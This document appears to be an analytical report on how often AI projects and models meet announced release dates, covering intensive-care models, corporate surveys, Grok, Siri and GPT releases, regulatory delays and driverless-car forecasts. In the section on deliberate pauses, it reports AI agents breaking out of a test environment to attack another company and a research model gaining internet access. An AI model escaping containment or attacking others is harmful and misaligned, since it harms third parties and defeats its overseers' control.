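Many of the studies were probably never meant to lead to a product. Of those that developed a model, 46% used MIMIC, a research database that academics can study without working in a hospital. A doctoral student can use it to compare two statistical methods and publish the result. Such a paper stays at level 4, but it isn't a failed attempt at deployment. Predicting death was the most common aim, with 403 studies, all at level 5 or below. More than half the studies above level 5 analysed videos or images.

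Recent studies have also had little time to produce working systems. Suppose a field starts 100 models in its first year, 200 in its second, 400 in its third and 800 in its fourth, and each reaches patients exactly three years after it starts. At the end of the fourth year, a reviewer would find only the first 100 in use, or 7% of the 1,500 models, even though all of them will eventually reach patients. Intensive care research has grown more slowly than this, but it has grown a lot. An earlier review found 494 studies from the whole period before July 2020, and the new one found more than twice as many in four years.

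The earlier review allows a rough upper estimate of how many designs reach a published test on a working ward. If each of the 25 studies above level 5 tested a different model, and all 25 models came from the earlier 494 studies, then about 5% of those 494 studies led to such a test within roughly four years. Some of the models must have come from elsewhere, so the true figure is probably lower. But the calculation misses any model that a hospital or company put into use without publishing a paper about it. The absence of studies at level 9 is also weak evidence about routine use, which gives researchers little new to write about.

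Growth can't explain everything. The share of studies that tested a model in a new setting rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024, so researchers were doing more of the checking that should come before use, while the share above level 5 rose only from 1% to 3%. The reviewers blame slow adoption, difficult legislation, poor fit with ward routines and a lack of money for anything except new models. Improving the model would solve few of these problems.

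Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, reached a similar conclusion from 34 systematic reviews, none of which gave evidence of routine, regulated use. These reviews add less support than 34 separate studies would, because different reviews often cover some of the same studies. Caliskan, Sari and Binokay (2026) provide a better comparison from another branch of medicine. In *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research*, they found that 77% of 66 studies were still at the laboratory stage and only two described systems in clinical use. The proportions are close to those in intensive care, though the two reviews used different scales.

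Caliskan and colleagues also cite a survey in which 59% of clinicians who treat eating disorders had begun to use AI tools, most often ChatGPT. AI was therefore reaching this field quickly, but mainly through general products, so the count of specialised research systems left out nearly all of it. Forecasting when clinicians will use AI requires a different base rate from forecasting whether a particular new design will reach them.

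Some AI systems reach patients but do not stay in use. Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, did well in randomised trials, but these tested only its original version, which followed fixed rules. It was later used with a generative AI feature that had been wrongly switched on. Its operators suspended it after it began to give harmful dieting advice.

### Where the 80% and 95% failure rates come from

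The 80% and 95% failure rates that people often quote when they doubt a company's AI plans are not counts of failed projects.

A 2024 report on why AI projects fail, by the American research institute RAND, says that "by some estimates" more than 80% do, about twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND did not measure this rate. It interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, which is a reasonable way to study the causes of failure. The 80% figure was already in circulation, with no common definition of failure and no time limit, so it can't serve as a base rate.

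The 95% comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group reviewed over 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. It reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production with a marked effect on productivity or profit.

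The 95% is therefore a share of organisations, including the 40% that had never evaluated such a tool. Of those that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20). The test was also demanding. A tool that staff used every day would not count unless someone had noticed a marked benefit, and the group looked for returns only about six months after the pilot. General chatbots did far better in the same report, where about 40% of organisations said they had deployed one. The eating disorder clinics showed the same contrast. One pilot in four is more useful than the 95%, but it comes from a small, non-random sample.

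Two much-quoted figures from Gartner, a market research company, are forecasts, so they can't be evidence for a base rate. In 2024 Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. In 2025 it predicted that they would cancel over 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027.

Gartner also ran a survey that comes closer to what a forecaster needs. In late 2023 it asked 644 people at organisations in the United States, Germany and Britain about their AI projects. On average, they said that 48% reached production and that the journey from prototype to production took eight months. S&P Global, a financial information company, surveyed more than 1,000 people in North America and Europe for a 2025 report. The average organisation had scrapped 46% of its projects between the proof of concept and wide use.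 (A more famous figure from the same survey, 42%, is the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects, and people often misquote it as the share of projects.)

In both surveys, respondents reported that roughly half of company AI projects get from a prototype to production. These figures depend on what respondents remembered and chose to report, and neither survey followed a fixed set of projects to the end. Many proofs of concept are also low-cost experiments that a company can reasonably expect to drop. Even so, one in two is a usable starting estimate for an ordinary business project that has a working prototype and relies mostly on proven models. It is too high for a company that has only an architecture document, because both surveys' rates cover only projects that have reached the prototype stage.

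## Announced and actual release dates of AI models and assistants

Release records show whether AI models and assistants came out by their announced dates, while surveys of company projects suggest only how often a prototype reaches production. The records are mostly for large developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, which have built many models before and often announce a new one when it is already in training or testing. Their dates should be easier to meet than a date for a system that exists only as an architecture document.

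### Seventeen announced dates

The table lists language models, and assistants built on them, whose developers publicly announced a release date in advance. An announced date counts if it is a day, month, season or year, or a definite period such as "over the next year". Looser phrases such as "in the coming weeks" don't count. The actual release date is the first day ordinary customers could use the system, even if they had to pay or join a waiting list. Tests with selected users don't count as releases. The outcomes are as of 7 December 2026.

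| System | First date (and when the developer gave it) | Later dates | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | Early 2024 (December 2023) | None | 8 February 2024 | None |
| Apple Intelligence, first features | Autumn 2024 (June 2024) | October 2024 | 28 October 2024 | None |
| Apple's personalised Siri | Within a year (June 2024) | "The coming year" (March 2025), then autumn 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 15 months |
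| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku | End of 2024 (June 2024) | End of October 2024 | 4 November 2024 | None |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | End of 2024 (June 2024) | Date withdrawn | Never released | No end date |
| xAI's Grok 2 | August 2024 (July 2024) | None | 13 August 2024 | None |
| xAI's Grok 3 | End of 2024 (July 2024) | None | 17 February 2025 | 48 days |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | End of January 2025 (December 2024) | None | 31 January 2025 | None |
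| xAI's Grok 3.5 | Early May 2025 (April 2025) | A week or so later | Never released; Grok 4 replaced it | No end date |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Summer 2025 (June 2025) | Mid-July, then no date | 5 August 2025 | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Summer 2025 (June 2025) | None | 7 August 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Just after 4 July 2025 (June 2025) | None | 9 July 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 5 | End of 2025 (August 2025) | Early 2026, end of 2026, early 2027 | Unreleased | 11 months so far |
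| xAI's Grok 4.5 | Mid-June 2026 (June 2026) | None | Still in private testing on 28 June | At least a week |
| xAI's Grok 4.6 | About 7 August 2026 (July 2026) | None | Out by 12 August 2026 | A few days at most |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 12 September 2026 (by early September) | A few days later | Still unreleased on 14 September | At least 2 days |
| xAI's Grok 4.8 | About the end of November 2026 (mid-November) | None | Still in beta testing | About a week so far |

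Nine of the 17 models and assistants (53%) met their first announced release date, counting Grok 4.6 as on time. The 17 are not a random sample. Nine are from xAI because its chief executive, Elon Musk, announces dates unusually often. xAI met three of its nine dates and the other companies met six of their eight, so the 53% depends heavily on how many of Musk's statements the list includes. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 74%.

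Developers also seem to miss deadlines more often when they announce them further ahead. Six of the deadlines were more than four months away when announced, and developers met only two of them (Apple Intelligence and Claude 3.5 Haiku). They met seven of the 11 shorter-range deadlines. The groups are too small to measure the difference, but one would expect it, since a company that announces a release for next month has usually finished most of the work.

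The rule also favors developers who put off naming a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2025 that GPT-5 was "months" away, and in March that the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would come "in the coming months". He didn't mention summer for either model until June, about two months before each was released.

### Grok 3 and Grok 5

Musk first said Grok 3 would arrive at the end of 2024, after training on 100,000 specialised chips, according to TMTPOST's *AI Giants Delay Release of Next-Generation Models* (2025). He was less definite that August, when he told a podcaster that it would "hopefully" arrive in 2024 "if we're lucky", according to TechCrunch's *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time* (2025). His first statement alone made him sound more confident in the date than he apparently was.

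Grok 3 began to reach users on 17 February 2025, 48 days late, with some features still in beta (Appetizer Mobile, *Elon introduces Grok 3*, 2025). Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page gives the release date as 9 April 2025, around when outside developers could first build on the model, which makes the delay 99 days. Both dates are correct, but delays in a table that mixed the two kinds of date would not be comparable.

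Grok 5 has fallen much further behind its announced release dates. In August 2025 Musk said it would be out by the end of the year and called it "crushingly good" (Kanchwala, 2025, *Elon Musk Claims Grok 4 Better Than ChatGPT-5*). By the end of 2025 the release was planned for the first quarter of 2026. On 4 August 2026 Musk said it should arrive before year-end, according to the software vendor CometAPI. On 10 November he suggested it would take another two or three months, which points to January or February 2027.

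The system called Grok 5 has changed as well. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article on the model, traces the changes. In November 2025 Musk described a model with 6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In April 2026 he said xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, and didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August he added a plan to train Grok 5 on all the data that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had produced in 25 years. In December he said the team had spent six to eight months rewriting its training software. xAI may no longer be building the original Grok 5, so it is hard to say how late that model is.

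Musk gave the first release date for both models before training had begun, and both missed it. They are the closest cases in the table to a design without an implementation, but they probably understate the delay to expect for a new architecture, because xAI had already trained earlier Groks and knew roughly how to make a larger one.

The smaller 2026 models had shorter delays. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) said xAI aimed to release the model that became Grok 4.5 publicly in mid-June. On 28 June it was still in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), and Musk promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.6 nearly kept to that pace. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, gave its expected release date as about 7 August, and Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI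 releases Grok 4.6*, reported its release on 12 August.

Grok 4.8 then fell behind schedule. Musk said in mid-September that it would finish its main training that week and start reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. On 10 November he said it had entered reinforcement learning, so this step appears to have slipped by about eight weeks before the release date did. In mid-November he described a trial with some users, followed by one or two weeks of polishing. Schock (2026) noted in *Grok 4.8* that this window had passed by 6 December with no official launch date.

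### Siri and the meaning of "the coming year"

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of its assistant, Siri, that would draw on a user's messages, calendar and other personal data and act inside apps. Apple said the features would arrive over the next year. In March 2025 it said they would take longer and that it expected to release them "in the coming year", which could mean by March 2026 or any time in 2026. Apple later said it meant 2026. It released the features in September 2026, which was on time by Apple's reading and six months late by the other.

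Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in 2025 that Apple had working software when it gave the demonstration, but that the software wasn't reliable enough and its underlying architecture had to be replaced. His account fits the theory that a good demonstration can come long before a dependable product. But it is Apple's own explanation for an embarrassing delay, and it is more comfortable for the company than some others.

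By July 2026 people outside Apple were using a test version of the new Siri. Christoffel, who had used it for a month, wrote in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for* (2026) that it would launch "this fall". Apple released it with the iPhone's new operating system on 14 September (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). Apple met its last announced date for Siri, while Grok 5 missed its later dates, which suggests judging a revised date by what people can already use rather than by the revision itself.

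Even then, not every iPhone owner got the new Siri on launch day. Apple had prepared a waiting list, according to AppleInsider's *You'll have to wait in line for Siri AI in iOS 27* (2026). *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Apple had said in June that the launch would exclude the European Union (EU) and China, and that it gave no date for the EU. The 15-month delay in the table therefore applies to American customers, and the delay for customers in the EU will be longer.

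### Dates that only the press reported

This table excludes Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model that often appears in lists of late AI releases, because Meta "has never publicly committed to a date" for it, according to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed the model first to June and then to "fall or later". These reports may well have been accurate about Meta's internal plans, but they are evidence of how its engineers forecast, not of how far to trust its public statements.

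The 2024 release date for GPT-5 came from the press. Several outlets reported during 2024 that OpenAI would release its next major model that year, and in October *The Verge* gave December as the target. Altman called that report "fake news". A week later he told users that good releases were coming before the end of the year but that none would be called GPT-5. GPT-5 was more than seven months late by the press's date, but its release was consistent with Altman's statement.

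A forecaster can use leaked dates but should list them separately from announced ones. A leaked date may reflect the company's internal target more accurately than an announced one. But people who leak dates have their own reasons for talking, and journalists have more reason to write about a delay than about a team that is on schedule.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning for AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power, and gave September 2026 as the date (OpenAI 2025, transcript). He warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Altman called them "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." He wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, the chips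 that train and run AI models.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Its description of the goal had changed since the earlier announcement.

| When | What the intern would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speed up OpenAI's researchers by using a lot of computing power | Not specified |
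| March 2026 | Take on a few specific research problems by itself, including work that takes a person a few days | Delegate the task |
| September 2026 | Carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Direct the work |

The March version comes from interviews with Pachocki. The phrase "by itself" is a journalist's paraphrase in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), though OpenAI did use the word "autonomous" there. *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, in The Decoder, quotes Pachocki's own words about the few days. The September version kept the few days but dropped or at least weakened the independence, since its wording was "under human direction" rather than "autonomous".

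OpenAI probably met its goal as worded in October, since its researchers had come to rely on AI agents every day and, the company found, were writing more code and running more experiments. The March wording is harder to satisfy. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, had needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. Three weeks later, an OpenAI research lead said that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*).

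None of the three descriptions specifies what result would count as success. A testable version might have required the system to finish half of a fixed set of three-day research tasks without help, with outside researchers choosing the tasks and judging the results. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that the same company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, likewise notes that the claim of success is based on the company's "own metrics".

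That is a reason to mark the hit as self-graded, but not to call it a miss. OpenAI published several unflattering figures along with the claim, including one about interventions that a company set on claiming success could have left out. The goal was also risky when OpenAI set it 11 months ahead, because nothing that deserved the name existed yet. Many sceptics would have predicted a longer slip.

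The table above omits this event because it was an internal capability, which outsiders couldn't check by trying the product. In 2025, the date was a goal that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach. By Altman's keynote in September 2026, after OpenAI had met the goal, it had become something the company had "predicted", in Constantin's summary. Developers can relabel a missed forecast as an aspiration, and evidently they can also do the reverse after a success.

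OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has kept that date since October 2025 but changed its description of the system. Pachocki first described a "fully automated AI researcher" able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. By mid-2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, interprets this change as a retreat from full autonomy but leaves open whether the reason was technical or social. In September, the company described a researcher that works "under human supervision".

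OpenAI may have good reasons for wanting people involved. But a system that does 30% of the research alongside people and one that runs projects alone could both pass as an automated AI researcher in March 2028, even though they could be years apart. Anyone who wants to hold the company to the date should write down now which one would count.

### Weak results and rebuilt software

Models seem to be late most often because they weren't good enough. xAI's Grok 4.7 is an unusually clear example. During reinforcement learning, the scoring penalised long answers too heavily, so the model learned to give up on hard tasks too soon and to check its work carelessly. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies this as the likely cause of the delay. The fault appeared only when the model was nearly finished, and xAI could not have scheduled the work of fixing it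 in advance.

According to the *Journal*, Behemoth's engineers struggled to improve the model enough to justify releasing it. TMTPOST and Nusca both linked such delays to the idea that making models larger was ceasing to work, but later models improved far too much for that to be a good general explanation. One late model is evidence about one team's training run, and anyone who used the delays of early 2025 to forecast the whole field would have predicted dates that were much too late.

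xAI also rebuilt its tools during the work. Musk gave the software rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He expects later models to benefit from the rewrite. If he is right, a plan that looks only at the next release would treat as pure delay what was partly an investment in the ones after it.

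A company can also finish a model and never release it. According to the TechCrunch article, Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but decided that releasing it didn't make economic sense. In May 2025, about five months after the original deadline for that model, the company released a more capable one, Claude Opus 4. Some customers may have found what they needed sooner in one of Anthropic's releases in between.

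### Computing power

Shortages of computing power have caused some short delays. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman wrote that the company had run out of graphics processors and that subscribers to its $20 plan would have to wait until the next week. The model worked, but OpenAI couldn't serve everyone at once.

A chip shortage is a less convincing explanation for Grok 5. The data centre that trains it also supplies Anthropic with computing power under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia processors, according to 新智元. A company badly short of chips probably wouldn't rent out so many. But the company may have done so because its own software wasn't ready to use them, or because it needed the money, so the agreement doesn't settle the question.

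### Regulation and regional delays

The AI policy research organisation GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Its paper, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, compares the EU and UK release dates with the American ones. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

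These percentages measure delay in Europe relative to America, not slip from the announced date. GovAI's data would count no delay for a model that reached both places together a year after its announced date, but would count one for a model that launched on time in America and a month later in Europe. Someone in Europe estimating when a model will arrive has to add the slip and the regional delay, and developers' announcements seldom mention the regional delay.

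GovAI counted 68 cases of delay or non-release, with the EU and UK counted separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, particularly its rules on training with personal data, and it held back systems for images, audio and live video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though the relevant provisions had applied for only ten months of the period. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as too little computing power, unsupported languages or an unready product. GovAI relied on public sources, and a company that isn't ready has some reason to blame a regulator in public, so the count of 56 may be a little high.

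The delays were also rarely serious for people who only wanted the best model available. Users in Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. Users in the EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could use the model through other software from the first day.

No publicly released model in the dataset was late to either market in the first five months of 2026. Siri became an exception in June, but it falls outside the dataset because of its date and because GovAI did not study Apple. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires large technology companies to open their systems to competitors. Delays under one kind of law can therefore become less common while another kind still delays a product. GovAI also notes a newer obstacle in the United States, where export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models,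 Fable and Mythos, after they became available.

### Deliberate pauses

OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model in mid-July 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for further safety tests and gave no new date. The company released the model about three weeks later. OpenAI cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so it had more reason to wait than it would with a model it can switch off.

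The pauses of 2026 came earlier in development. In July, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to tighter restrictions. The computing power OpenAI gave to models of that class fell by a further 59% in the following week.

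Most of that computing power went to other models, whose increased share offset about 85% of the fall. A pause can therefore delay one system and speed up another. Forecasters would have had to account for the restriction when predicting Astra's date, but could largely have ignored that week when predicting OpenAI's research as a whole.

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause it cancelled the launch of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman said the update had done slightly worse on a few evaluations and described the decision as an "abundance of caution".

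These pauses lasted between 11 days and about three weeks, so they account for little of the delay recorded so far. Grok 5 has slipped by more than ten times as long, and OpenAI announced its research intern on time even after the July pause. But most dates in the table come from years when such pauses were rare, and Pachocki, whose company has more experience of them than most, expects voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". A forecaster looking at a 2028 date should therefore allow more time for pauses than the past record suggests, though how much more is a guess.

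### Missing hits and unfinished misses

If the table covered only models that eventually came out, the on-time share would rise from 53% to 69% (nine of 13). The increase would come entirely from excluding Claude 3.5 Opus, Grok 3.5, Grok 4.8 and Grok 5, which had not reached general release by 7 December.

Unfinished cases also distort the length of delays. A list compiled on 1 January 2026 would have shown Grok 5 as one day late. By 7 December it was 341 days late, and the final figure is still unknown. An average that uses today's number is too low, and one that leaves Grok 5 out is lower still. The delay is best recorded as "at least 11 months". Statisticians can analyze such entries with the survival methods that Raff applied to unfinished reproductions of machine learning papers.

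News coverage creates the opposite bias by making missed dates easier to find. Journalists write about a missed date when the product is delayed and again when it arrives, but when a company meets its date, they review the product without mentioning the schedule. Suppose developers give 100 dates and meet 60. If a researcher finds 80% of the misses but only 40% of the hits, the list has 32 misses and 24 hits, and the on-time share appears to be 43% instead of 60%. The table probably has some of this bias despite a deliberate search for hits, because short-range dates that were met are the easiest to overlook.

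At least four of the 17 releases (24%) came more than three months late or never came, compared with 47% of the software announced between 1985 and 1995 that Bayus, Jain and Rao studied. AI developers may be more punctual than those software companies, or they may wait longer before naming a date. The table favours the second explanation, because three of those four releases were among the six with longer-range dates.

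## The record of driverless car forecasts

Companies developing driverless cars named release dates years ahead, before any of them had a product, and most of those dates have now passed. Their forecasts are the best record of how distant release dates for AI products turn out, since companies usually announce a language model within months of releasing it. However, a car can kill somebody, so its developer has more to prove before release than a chatbot developer does.

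A driverless car carries passengers with nobody on board ready to take over. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) points out that "self-driving car" originally included a family car that anyone could own. The term now usually means a robotaxi, a driverless car that people hail like a taxi. A company can therefore launch robotaxis and still miss the date it gave for self-driving cars in the 2015 sense.

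### The companies' dates

Most of the dates below come from senior executives. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave his in 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars. Elon Musk gave dates for Tesla in a 2015 interview with *Fortune*, at a 2019 investor event and on an earnings call in January 2025. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced its target in August 2016, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer published his forecast in an essay the next month. In 2017, General Motors (GM) gave investors a date for its subsidiary Cruise. Where a company named only a year, the slip is measured from the end of that year.

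| Company and date of statement | What it said would happen | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people using driverless cars within five years | Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 3 years |
| Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Private owners still had to supervise their cars in October 2026 | Almost 9 years so far |
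| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless cars in large numbers, without steering wheels, by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing the system, in 2022 | Cancelled |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars giving most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and people still drive most of its passengers | Over 5 years so far |
| GM's Cruise, November 2017 | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | A small service opened in San Francisco in 2022; GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 | About 2 years for the small service; the large one never came |
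| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Paid rides began in June 2025 with staff on board, and some cars ran without them from January 2026 | 5 years for the first driverless rides; almost 6 so far for the million |
| Tesla, January 2025 | Driverless paid rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 | The same service | About 7 months |
| Waymo, 2025 | Five more US cities in 2026, making ten | 14 cities by early September 2026 | None |

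Only one of the eight dates was met. People remember bold dates that failed, so one in eight is not a base rate. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true by January 2026. But he chose and judged the predictions himself, and he doesn't count a service as driverless if remote staff help the cars. By a looser standard, some of the 18 would count as late rather than unfulfilled.

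For almost a decade, Musk also gave a new date for self-driving Teslas almost every year, each one or two years away. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In January 2021 he was "highly confident" that Teslas would drive more reliably than people that year, and a year later he said he would be "shocked" if they didn't do so in 2022. In October 2024 he expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025. One unsolved problem caused most of these misses, so they are not independent, but by 2022 a forecaster still had good reason to add several years to any new date. Similar caution applies to Musk's later dates for Grok.

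### Services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operated in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and over 400,000 a week by February 2026. In September, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, based on data from the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By comparison, Lyft reported more than 800 million rides in 2024, nearly all with human drivers.

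Waymo easily beat its promise of five new cities, but it will probably miss a larger one. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said a new investment would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year. It had added nine by the end of October. "Help it expand" might cover preparation as well as paid rides, so Waymo could still argue that it kept the promise.

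Waymo's fleet forecasts have a similar history. In 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Waymo had about 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025, when it stopped taking deliveries of finished ones. Because 20,000 was a maximum, Waymo technically broke no promise. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company now aims to grow from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both targets come from unnamed sources, and it is too early to judge either.

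Tesla's service is much smaller, and it has been harder to tell whether anyone supervises the cars. In January 2026, Musk announced that Tesla was removing safety monitors (employees who ride along to intervene) from its cars in Austin. Signs that the whole Austin fleet ran without monitors appeared only in August, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the June 2025 date is counted as met only when the whole fleet ran without monitors, it slipped by almost 14 months, twice the figure in the table.

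By early November, Tesla offered rides without a safety monitor in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Musk had wanted to reach Dallas, Houston, Miami, Phoenix, Las Vegas and San Francisco by the end of 2025. Tesla opened in the first three at most seven months late, and the other three are not among the cities listed.

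Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, gives a conflicting account, in which every Tesla robotaxi had a human driver either inside or in a car following behind. Tesla may have stopped this soon afterwards, or both accounts could be true, because "no monitor in the car" doesn't rule out a second car. A date for "unsupervised" driving should therefore specify where supervisors are not allowed to be.

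Private owners are still waiting for driverless cars. Tesla said in October 2026 that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, might reach customers by the end of the year. Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that customers would not be able to use it.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Suppose deaths occur at a rate of p per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a company needs enough miles without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

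e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

US road crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. By what statisticians call the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death to show that they have a lower death rate. Kalra and Paddock, of RAND, published this calculation in 2016 with a slightly lower US rate and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

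Alphabet's chief executive said in October 2026 that Waymo had passed 300 million miles, as 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reported. That would meet the requirement if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. If that death counts against Waymo, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles, and a second death would raise it to 525 million. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so each further death could delay meeting the requirement by more than half a year.

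Counting every such death is harsh on Waymo, whose empty car was standing still. Other parts of the comparison favor Waymo. The national death rate includes fast rural roads and drunk drivers, so a careful driver on city streets would be a tougher standard. The 300 million miles also come from many versions of the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

Tesla's robotaxis had driven just over a million unsupervised miles by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). That is far too few to show that they are as safe as human drivers, because even a million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above three per million miles, 250 times the human average.

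Companies can measure less serious crashes much sooner than fatal ones. Hubbard reports 201 Waymo collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, counting even minor contact. With that many events, chance would shift the rate by only about 14% either way, so one quarter is enough for a useful estimate. Fewer small collisions plausibly mean fewer deaths, but that needs separate evidence.

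Waymo opened to the public about six years before its cars had driven 250 million miles. Regulators evidently accepted other evidence, so the need for full statistical proof did not delay the first service. That proof matters more for a claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, which Musk expected to be true of Teslas in 2021.

### Why the first ride came so long before the service

In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Waymo opened its service there in 2025, more than nine years later. Part of the gap exists because small chances of failure add up, so a car that handles one route well can still fail somewhere on thousands of others.

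The remaining failures often involve situations that nobody rehearsed. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. This had worked in smaller outages, but that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks describes a Waymo outside his house that repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load hanging off its back. He had to stand in front of the car to stop it.

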